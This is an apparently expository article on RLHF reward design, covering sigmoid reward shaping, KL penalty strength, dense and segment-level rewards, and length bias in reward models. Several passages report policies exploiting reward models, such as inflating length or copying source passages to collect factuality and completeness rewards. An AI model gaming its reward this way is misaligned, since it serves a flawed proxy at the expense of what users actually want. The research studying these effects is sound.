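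Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of responses from the sigmoid run on Gemma2-2B. One preferred the policy's response in 70% of the pairs and the other in 71.5%, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5-nano. Each researcher agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75% of the pairs.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has a limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. A team that evaluates checkpoints often and keeps the best one should gain much less than the table suggests. DPO, which uses no explicit reward, also did better than PPO or GRPO with the sigmoid in several of these tests.

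### What a collapsed baseline can show

PPO on raw scores does not typically produce a policy that wins only 0.1% of comparisons against its own starting point. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also trained on UltraFeedback without normalizing or reshaping the score, using a 13-billion-parameter model, γ = 1 and β = 0.05. After one pass over the data, the model's average across 11 benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 62.2, while DPO reached 61.0. The researchers found PPO quite robust to differences in the range of their reward models' scores, though training occasionally collapsed when they ran more than one pass.

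Their β was ten times the one that Fu and colleagues used, and this may explain much of the difference. What matters for the policy is β divided by the slope of the transformation, which is the strength of the penalty measured in raw points of score. At a β of 0.005, the strengths are as follows:

| Lead over the reference answer | Unshaped score | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
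| 6 | 0.005 | 2.0 |

The sigmoid run therefore started with a penalty as strong as the one Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, and the penalty grew as scores rose. The unshaped run's penalty started at a quarter of that strength and never increased. Fu and colleagues got better responses from unshaped scores when they raised β from 0.01 to 0.1, so the unshaped baseline was probably far from its best. The baseline with standardized scores probably was too, since most open-source PPO code uses standardized scores without this kind of collapse.

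Their sampling settings may have added to the instability. They sampled each token from only the 50 most probable, and within those from only the top 90% of the probability. If the program computes log-ratios from the full distribution, as their pseudocode suggests, this truncation distorts the KL estimate.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that reshaping the score helps in well-tuned runs, because they varied β both with and without reshaping and compared the results at equal divergence. However, they tested the log-sigmoid rather than the sigmoid, and they used very small reward models, whose high scores are probably less reliable than those of larger ones. A similar comparison for the sigmoid would show how much of its advantage remains once the unshaped run has a suitable β.

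### Choosing β again

A bounded reward can pay for only a limited amount of drift. At the start of training, the policy and the reference answers come from the same model, so by symmetry the average sigmoid reward is exactly 0.5. It can never exceed 1. A trained policy is better than the starting model under the KL-penalized objective only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty, and therefore

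$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \frac{1-0.5}{\beta}=\frac{0.5}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.05, this limit is 10 nats, or about 0.03 nats per token in a 300-token answer. The limit applies to the objective, so an unstable run can still exceed it temporarily.

The optimum is usually well inside the limit, because each further increase in score adds less reward. The next table gives rough figures, assuming that the starting model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the reference answer has an average score.

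| β | Limit with the sigmoid | Optimum with the sigmoid | Optimum with raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 nats | 2 nats | 200 nats |
| 0.0125 | 40 nats | 5 nats | 3,200 nats |
| 0.005 | 100 nats | 8 nats | 20,000 nats |

Actual scores stop following a bell curve before they reach the raw-score figures, but the two kinds of reward still need different values of β. A β of 0.05, which works for many raw scores, would keep a policy trained on the sigmoid reward very close to its starting point. A β of 0.005 gives that policy reasonable room to improve but hardly restrains one trained on raw scores.

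The log-sigmoid also needs a smaller β. If the reference answer is at the 85th percentile of the same bell curve, the average reward starts at about −1.4 and can't rise above 0, so the limit on divergence is about 1.4/β nats. Wang and colleagues report that the transformed reward needed a weaker penalty to reach the same divergence. They used β from 0.09 to 0.29 for raw helpfulness scores and from 0.02 to 0.14 for transformed ones.

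The sigmoid's slope is 1/4 at the start, so a developer who switches from raw scores can divide the old β by 4 to keep the same initial balance between score and penalty. For example, an old β of 0.05 becomes 0.0125. It then makes sense to try values above and below the new β and compare the resulting policies at similar divergences.

Applying a sigmoid to the score also affects other settings. If the program gives unfinished responses a fixed reward of −1 after the sigmoid, that is lower than any finished response can get, so the policy never gains by running past the length limit. If the program instead replaces the score with −1 before the sigmoid, an unfinished response can still get a higher reward than a poor finished one. A critic copied from the reward model predicts raw scores, which may be several points away from any possible sigmoid reward, so it should learn to predict the new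 rewards before the policy starts to change.

Advantage normalization makes the choice of β especially important late in training. Suppose every response in a batch scores 5 to 7 points above its reference answer, so that the sigmoid rewards differ by at most 0.006. Without a KL penalty, normalization would enlarge these differences until they had as much influence as a real difference in quality, and training would keep pushing the policy toward higher scores. With β at 0.005, a difference of 2 nats in log-ratio changes the reward by 0.01, which is more than the sigmoid rewards differ. The update then mostly favours the responses closest to the reference model.

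## Paying the whole response, its segments or its tokens

However a developer transforms the score, it remains one number, which the program normally adds at the end token. The program could also pay part of it earlier, after each sentence or each token. It is easy to confuse this choice with a different one, which is whether the update treats the whole response as one action or each token as an action of its own. The two choices are independent:

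| | Whole response as one action | Each token as an action |
|---|---|---|
| One payment at the end | REINFORCE, RLOO | Standard PPO |
| Payments along the way | The program adds up the payments before the update | PPO with dense rewards |

People compared whole responses, so a single reward per response matches what they judged, but it carries little information about any one token. Dense rewards, given to segments or tokens, can speed up learning, but they can also reinforce something that nobody preferred.

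### One action or many

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, treats the response as one action. It multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by $R(y)$, the score minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Every token therefore gets the same weight. If each token is an action, its weight is only the sum of the rewards from that token on, $G_t=r_t+\dots+r_T$. Shen and colleagues prove that this change doesn't affect the average gradient. The earlier rewards are already fixed when the policy chooses token $t$, so they have no average effect, for the same reason that k1 in the loss has none. Leaving them out only changes the noise. If the response gets a single score at the end and γ is 1, that score is part of $G_t$ at every token, so only the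 KL terms of earlier tokens drop out.

Treating tokens as actions therefore makes little difference by itself. PPO differs from REINFORCE more in using clipping and a critic, whose errors bias the advantages when λ is below 1. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that preference training needs neither clipping nor a critic. A fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they expect the noise that both guard against to be mild.

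They compared PPO with three simpler methods. "Vanilla policy gradient" still treats each token as an action and uses a critic, but sets λ to 1 and drops clipping. REINFORCE treats the response as one action and subtracts the average of all earlier rewards. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

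Four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of about −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4.

The researchers trained Pythia-6.9B on Reddit summaries, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's output to the dataset's reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
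|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The comparison between REINFORCE and vanilla policy gradient comes closest to testing one action against many, and the gap is only 0.3 to 3 points. Vanilla policy gradient and PPO differ by more, 3 to 20 points, and λ seems to be the main cause. In a separate test on Llama, the reward during training was highest with λ at 1 and fell with each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0). Removing clipping made little difference, since clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. RLOO's further lead comes from a better baseline, which requires generating several responses per prompt.

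PPO probably could have done better here. Its Llama policy's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for vanilla policy gradient and 61 for RLOO with four responses. A critic that hasn't yet learned the scores' offset can push a policy towards such short answers. Huang and colleagues' best PPO model, also built on Pythia-6.9B, did considerably better on Reddit summaries, although with a different judge. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, setting the policy's λ to 1 gave the worst result once the critic had its own pre-training. PPO's bias may therefore be a problem more because of poor critics than because of preference training.

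GRPO, which also uses one advantage per response, outperformed PPO by a smaller margin in the preference experiments of *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*.

### What a single payment costs

Suppose that response scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and that a better word at one position raises the average score by 0.1. If the policy samples each of the two words in $n$ responses, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of $1.5\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing that error to 0.1, the size of the effect, takes about 450 responses with each word. If the sentence containing the word had its own reward, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 50 responses with each word would give the same standard error.

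Sentence-level rewards achieve the full reduction in noise only if each token's update excludes the rewards for other sentences. With γ and λ at 1, a token's weight still includes every later reward, so rewarding each sentence as it ends removes only the noise from earlier sentences. A lower λ reduces the influence of distant rewards, and a good critic subtracts the part of them that it can predict. Dense rewards also make the critic easier to train, because it no longer has to learn everything from the end of the response.

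### When a split leaves the goal unchanged

Suppose that the program makes payments $d_1,\dots,d_T$ in place of the score, and that for every response they add up to the score plus a number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. With γ at 1, every policy then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\big]$$

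The last term is the same for all policies, so the best policy under one reward is also the best under the other. This holds however the program divides the score, even if the division makes no sense. If γ is below 1, the argument fails because a reward counts for more when it is given earlier.

Segment or token rewards that don't add up to the response's original score change the goal, even if they are small. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce a three-sentence answer with a score of 2.0 and a twelve-sentence answer with a score of 1.5. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces the short answer about 22,000 times as often as the long one. Adding 0.1 for every sentence, perhaps to give the policy some reward early on, raises the totals to 2.3 and 2.7, and the optimal policy then produces the long answer about 3,000 times as often as the short one. A small penalty per sentence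 would have the opposite effect and could make a poor short answer more likely than a better long one.

The program can keep the early encouragement and still preserve the goal by subtracting it again at the end, so that the final payment is the score minus 0.1 for each sentence. This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. As Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method starts from any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each state. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. The program adds to the ordinary reward

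$$F_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

In the discounted total, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all but two of them cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F_t=\gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

If Φ is zero for every finished response, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. It depends on the prompt alone, so the policy can't affect it. Unlike the simple sum argument, this result holds for any γ. In the example, the potential is 0.1 times the number of sentences so far, and it drops to zero when the response ends.

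Even when splitting the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, PPO may not move towards it. PPO weights each token by the rewards from that token onwards. The proof that earlier rewards can be left out assumes that the text before the token already determines them. That assumption fails if the program scores the finished response and then spreads the score over its tokens. Suppose it divides the score evenly over 100 tokens, and a better last token raises the score from 1 to 2. The 99 earlier tokens receive 0.99 of that gain, and the last token receives only 0.01. The last token still incurs its full KL penalty, which is 0.02 for a log-ratio of 0.4 with β at 0.05, so the update would discourage a token that doubled the score. REINFORCE avoids the problem by adding up all the rewards first, but then the split has no effect.

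The individual rewards in a dense scheme therefore have to add up to the original score, apart from a constant for each prompt, and each one should depend only on the text written up to that point. Developers can check the sum before training by comparing the total reward with the original score on several responses to each prompt. The difference should be the same for all responses to a given prompt, regardless of length.

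### Human labels on parts of a response

The most direct way to get dense rewards is to ask people which parts of a response are wrong. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, pay a reward at the last token of each segment:

$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t=T_j^k]\;w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

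Here $k$ is a type of error, $R_k$ is its reward model and $w_k$ is its weight. $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere.

Their first experiment passes both tests. They trained GPT-2 large to continue web text without toxic language, using the Perspective API, a toxicity detector trained on human annotations. The baseline gave one reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The dense version gave a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus its toxicity afterward. These differences telescope, so they sum to the baseline's reward plus a constant.

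| Policy | Highest toxicity among four samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.6 |
| One payment | 0.130 | 11.8 |
| A payment per sentence | 0.081 | 9.8 |

Perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, is a rough check on fluency, and lower is better. Both versions had the same goal, so the difference comes from how well PPO optimized for it. This is the clearest evidence that the timing of rewards matters, though the texts were at most 48 tokens long. The improvement required an extra query to the detector for every sentence.

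For the second experiment, people marked errors in answers that a T5-large model wrote to factual questions, using given passages. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The relevance model gave each part of a sentence −1 if it predicted an error there and +1 if it didn't, and the factuality model did the same for each full sentence. A third model scored completeness once, at the end of the answer. For comparison, the same workers ranked whole answers for ordinary preference training. Each kind of labelling took about six minutes per question.

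Evaluators preferred the answers trained on detailed feedback 30.5% of the time, preferred those trained on whole-answer preferences 24.5% of the time, and judged the rest ties. The detailed labels also contain more information, so this result doesn't show that denser rewards caused the gain. The preference model correctly predicted people's choices between whole answers only 57% of the time, while the completeness model got 71% of its own comparisons right.

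The payments also fail the sum test, since an answer with more correct sentences earns more. Factuality had a weight of 0.5. After training, the factuality model approved about 82% of sentences, so the average sentence earned roughly 0.3. When Wu and colleagues removed one reward at a time, answer length changed as one would expect from this:

| Rewards in use | Average length |
|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 97 |
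| All three | 102 |
| Without factuality | 78 |
| Without relevance | 179 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages, which raised its rewards for both factuality and completeness. The relevance reward limited length by penalizing each superfluous clause. The result depended on the balance between this penalty and the other two rewards, whereas a sum-preserving reward does not separately reward length.

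### Dividing the existing score

Other methods need no new labels and divide the score that the reward model already gives. Chan and colleagues use the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token's representation contributes when the network computes its output at the last token. They average the weights over the attention heads of the last layer and rescale them so that the weights $\alpha_t$ of the response's tokens add up to 1. Each token then receives

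$$d_t=w\,\alpha_t\,r(x,y)+(1-w)\,r(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]$$

where $w$ sets how much of the score the program spreads out. The network computes the attention weights while scoring the response, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

The paper presents this as potential-based shaping, but the proof has two weaknesses. Its first version adds the shares on top of the full score, so the total is twice the score. With a KL penalty, that has the same effect as halving β. The formula above avoids this by keeping the total constant, but it still has the second weakness. The potential contains the score of the finished response, so it is not a function of the text so far. The best policy stays the same by the sum argument, but PPO gives late tokens too little credit.

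The experiments compared splitting the reward by attention with giving it all at once and with splitting it evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Attention shares | One payment | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Reddit summaries (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
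| Dialogue (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward evenly across tokens achieved about 85% of the gain, even though an even split carries no information about which tokens mattered. Most of the benefit there came from giving reward before the end of the response. On film reviews, the even split did worse than a single reward at the end, so the attention weights did contribute something. In 69% of comparisons, an automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention-weighted rewards to the one trained with a single reward.

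The researchers also varied the length of the film reviews from 20–30 tokens to 140–160. When the whole reward came at the end, more runs failed as the reviews got longer, while every dense version remained stable, including the even split. GAE may explain the difference. With λ at 0.95 and an uninformative critic, the first of 150 tokens is credited with 0.05% of a score given at the end, but 13% of one spread evenly across the tokens. Setting λ to 1 or training the critic first might also have helped, and the researchers say they didn't search extensively for better settings.

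They also report a much lower critic loss with attention shares, but part of that drop occurs because the critic predicts only the remaining reward, which shrinks as the response goes on. With an even split, the average squared error would fall to about a third even if the critic were no better at predicting the score.

Attention shares all have the same sign, so if a response has a positive score, a false sentence that drew the reward model's attention gets a large positive reward. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy for importance and instead divides the score among segments according to their Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all possible orders of adding the segments. Suppose that an empty response scores 0, segment A alone scores 1, segment B alone scores 0, and both together score 2. A adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes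 second, so its value is 1.5. B adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5.

Shapley values always add up to the score of the full response minus that of the empty one, and a segment that lowers the score gets a negative value. But $n$ segments have $2^n$ subsets, so exact values are practical to compute only for short responses. The reward model also has to score text with segments missing, which is unlike anything in its training data. *S2T-RLHF* adds that the values can be sensitive to noise in the reward model.

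### Token rewards from a preference-trained policy

A policy trained with DPO already contains a reward for every token. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, give it as

$$d_t=\beta_0\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\beta_0$ is the β of the DPO training. Zhong and colleagues proposed using such rewards in PPO in 2024. Their method first trains a policy with DPO, freezes it and then pays the new policy for each token that the frozen one favours more than the reference model does.

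In theory this reward passes both tests. The payments add up to $\beta_0$ times the log-ratio of the whole response, which equals the reward implied by DPO minus a constant for the prompt. Each payment also depends only on the token and the text before it. If the DPO policy is exactly optimal, the payment is a difference of potentials:

$$d_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad V(s)=\beta_0\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta_0}\big]$$

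$V(s)$ is a kind of average score over the reference model's possible completions of the response, with extra weight on the good ones. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 1 and two equally likely tokens lead to final scores of 1 and 0. $V$ is 0.62 before the choice, so the better token receives 0.38 and the worse one −0.62. A perfect critic would assign much the same credit, but here that credit is available from the first batch.

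There is a catch in the KL term. With these payments and a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_0/\beta}$$

If β equals $\beta_0$, this is the DPO policy, and PPO can at best reproduce the model that supplied the rewards. With a smaller β, PPO exaggerates that model's preferences, including its mistakes. To learn anything else, PPO needs another source of reward, such as an ordinary reward model's score. *S2T-RLHF* also objects that the approach inherits the limitations of DPO's model of preferences and complicates the training pipeline.

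Zhu and colleagues use the same token rewards in DPO instead of PPO. Each token's reward adjusts how far DPO may move the model from the reference model at that token. This raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by up to 6.2 points over the best baseline, which suggests that the token rewards contain useful information, but not that PPO would gain as much from them.

### Reward models for segments

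A reward model can also learn to score parts of a response from comparisons of whole responses. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* argues that single tokens are too small for this, because a token is often only part of a word. The method starts a new segment wherever the supervised model's next-token prediction is uncertain, meaning its entropy exceeds a threshold (1.75 in the main experiments). A segment can contain up to about 20 tokens.

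The reward model gives each segment a number. During training, the average over the $N$ segments of a response takes the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$e(x,y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(\text{segment}_i)$$

During PPO, the program divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. The researchers trained reward models for whole responses, sentences, segments and tokens, then ran PPO with each on UltraFeedback prompts, using β = 0.01. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

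| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.9% | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1% | 26.2% | 25.1% |
| Token | 27.8% | 22.5% | 23.8% |

Segment rewards worked best with all three models, and also on two other benchmarks. Finer units weren't always better than whole responses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Phi-3-mini scored only 27.2% with token rewards, compared with 31.3% with a single reward for the whole response, although token rewards worked better than the single reward with the other two models.

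Part of the difference may arise because the reward model learned to predict preferences from the *average* segment reward, while PPO maximizes the *sum*. The reward model ranks a response with 10 segments averaging 0.5 above one with 20 segments averaging 0.4, but the total reward under PPO is 5 for the first and 8 for the second. On Llama-3-8B, the segment method led token rewards by only 1.3 points with length control but by 7.7 points without it, and its answers were 30% longer.

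Normalization limits this incentive. The program fits the mean and standard deviation of segment rewards as linear functions of $\log p$, where $p$ is the segment's relative position in the response, from just above 0 to 1 at the end. It then subtracts the mean from each segment's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so an ordinary segment gets about zero and extra segments raise the total reward only if they are better than usual. As the policy improves, more of its segments score above the estimated mean.

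The position-dependent fit mattered a great deal. Without any normalization, the length-controlled win rate on Phi-3-mini was 19.6%, barely above the starting model's. Using one mean and standard deviation for all segments gave 17.3%, even though this also makes the average segment reward zero. Typical rewards probably differ between the beginning and end of a response, so a single correction would leave rewards too high at some positions and too low at others.

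*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* reports two hybrid runs on Phi-3-mini that separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reward timing. One run used the segment model but gave its average score as a single reward at the end of the response. The win rate was 27.2%, about the same as with an ordinary reward model. The segment model was therefore no better at scoring whole responses, and the full method's gain came from giving rewards during the response, from summing the segment scores instead of averaging them, or from both.

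The reverse combination, in which an ordinary reward model scored every segment, lowered the win rate to 14.4% and shortened the average answer to 691 characters, less than half its length before PPO. If this reward model's outputs on unfinished text were mostly negative, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, each extra segment would have reduced the policy's total reward, and the best way to avoid that was to stop early.

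### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* argues that very fine-grained rewards amplify the reward model's noise, and that sentences are a safer unit because people judge claims and refusals rather than word fragments. It keeps the ordinary reward model and estimates each sentence's influence by making up to three variants of the sentence, each with one word deleted. A regression then relates the changes in score to changes in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to produce an influence vector for each sentence.

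The method then treats the sentences as parties bargaining over the score. A sentence's utility $u_i$ measures how well its influence vector aligns with a weighted sum of all the vectors. The weights come from a rule based on Nash bargaining, a solution from game theory for dividing a joint gain, which keeps a few sentences from taking nearly everything. Within each sentence, a small network gives every token a positive number $a_{i,t}$. The shares are

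$$R_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,r(x,y),\qquad d_{i,t}=\frac{a_{i,t}}{\sum_k a_{i,k}}\,R_i$$

These payments add up to the score, but the program doesn't actually make them. It computes a single advantage $A$ for the response and multiplies it by a limited weight for each token:

$$A_t=A\,\Big[(1-m)+m\,\operatorname{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's share of the score, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $m$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The weights depend on the token itself and everything after it, as well as the text before it, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the original objective, and the sum argument doesn't apply. If they depended only on the text before each token, they would act like a separate learning rate for each position and leave the objective unchanged. The limit on the weights keeps the distortion small.

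The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows the full method's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, according to two judges.

| Opponent | GPT-4o-mini | 7-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one payment | 17 | 12 |
| Attention shares | 14 | 5 |
| Shapley values (SCAR) | 5 | 2 |
| Sentence shares only | 19 | 5 |
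| Token shares only | 7 | 9 |

The method clearly outperforms a single reward for the whole response, but it outperforms Shapley values only slightly. Which half of the method matters more depends on the judge. Using sentence shares alone appears weaker than using token shares alone by GPT-4o-mini's margins, but the reward model's margins point the other way.

The case for sentence shares rests more on stability. Over the first 1,000 steps, the average change in the PPO objective between measurements was 0.011 with a single reward for the whole response, 0.006 with token shares only, and 0.001 with sentence shares, whether alone or combined with token shares. Late in training the four averages were much closer, between 0.007 and 0.011. The reported spreads, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of these differences. In separate tests with higher learning rates, training with token shares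 alone was more prone to early instability. The deletions also add a lot of computation, since a ten-sentence response can need 30 extra passes through the reward model.

Reweighting a single advantage can work well when the weights add information that the reward lacks. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions about several images, using checkable answers instead of human preferences. A model could often guess correctly from one image, and the reward didn't distinguish such guesses from answers that combined the images. *ASTERISM* therefore compared each token's probability given all the images with its probability given only the most helpful one, and moved credit towards tokens that needed more than one image. Scores on the paper's benchmark rose by 2.6 to 6.0 points across three models, more than twice the gain from any other training objective tested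 on the same data.

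## Length, safety and other terms added to the reward

A single learned score is often not enough, however it is scaled or divided. It may favour something labellers never meant to reward, most often length. People also want several things from an answer at once, and these can conflict. For example, a flat refusal is usually the safest reply to a dangerous request and the least helpful one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall verdict.

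Developers therefore add terms. With several scores $r_k$, weights $w_k$ and a charge of α for each of the response's $|y|$ tokens, the total reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)\;-\;\alpha\,|y|\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fixed −1 for an unfinished response serves a similar purpose.

### How much of the gain is length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by their upvotes, and RLCD contains machine-generated preferences about dialogue. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the score rose within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignores the text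 and depends only on how close its length is to a target $L$:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

Win rates are against the supervised model, according to a simulated panel of language model judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after ordinary PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain found at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
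| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight supervised responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because response lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept responses shorter, the share was 15%.

PPO with the length-only reward must have changed something besides length, so the result doesn't mean that the judges simply prefer long answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight supervised responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to fill the space. Without the penalty, the length-only win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.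 The experiment mainly shows that beating the supervised model is a weak test of a reward model, since a reward based only on length can pass it.

The preference data only slightly favor longer responses. Always choosing the longer response matches the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models had a stronger length bias. Among eight responses to the same prompt, their scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 on average. The reward models learned little from most training pairs, and their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer response.

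Rebalancing the data so that the preferred response was as often the shorter one as the longer one helped on Stack. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model's accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, and on RLCD the correlation between its scores and response length hardly changed.

### Charging for each token

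The simplest remedy leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a charge for length. Singhal and colleagues used

$$R'(x,y)=r(x,y)+\left(1-\frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where $N$ is a length they did not want the policy to exceed and σ is a moving average of the scores' standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then failed to rise during training. On RLCD, the average length fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the result to ordinary PPO only 44% of the time.

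*ODIN* (2024) points out that the right charge also depends on how strongly the score and length vary together. The charge that makes the reward uncorrelated with length is

$$\alpha=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,|y|)}{\operatorname{Var}(|y|)}$$

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the correlation between them is 0.72, as on WebGPT. Then α is 0.0144 points per token, or 1.44 points per 100 tokens. Setting α 10% too low leaves a bonus of 0.14 points per 100 tokens. At β = 0.05, that bonus multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing a response 100 tokens longer by about 18. The covariance also shifts as the policy changes, so *ODIN* treated α as a constant to tune. Its length penalty improved the trade-off between quality and length for both PPO and ReMax, a critic-free algorithm.

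A length penalty that suits one reward model may not suit another. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) ranked chatbots using several public reward models, subtracting 0.001 points per character from each model's scores. The penalty brought most of the rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and human users, but it made one worse and had no effect on another, because the models' scores had different scales.

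The program can subtract the length penalty α at every token or subtract the total penalty at the end. With γ = 1 the total is the same, but subtracting α at each token makes the critic's task easier, as other dense rewards do.

### A separate output for length

*ODIN* instead trains the reward model to keep length out of the score. The final layer has two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and their sum takes the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. The training adds a second loss, computed over each batch:

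$$\big|\rho(r_Q,|y|)\big|-\rho(r_L,|y|)$$

Here ρ is the correlation coefficient. The loss is lowest when the length output correlates perfectly with length and the quality output is uncorrelated with length. Another term pushes the two outputs' weight vectors towards a right angle. Normalizing both vectors prevents training from satisfying these terms by setting the quality weights to zero. PPO then uses only $r_Q$.

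The researchers trained Vicuna-7B on about 22,000 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The quality output's correlation with length was −0.03, and it still predicted 69.2% of people's choices. They then ran many configurations and compared the policies' win scores at equal average length, with GPT-4 as the judge. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, policies trained with *ODIN* did better than the best PPO policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even with tuned reward clipping and length penalties. Eight students who compared policies of similar length also preferred those trained with *ODIN* to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

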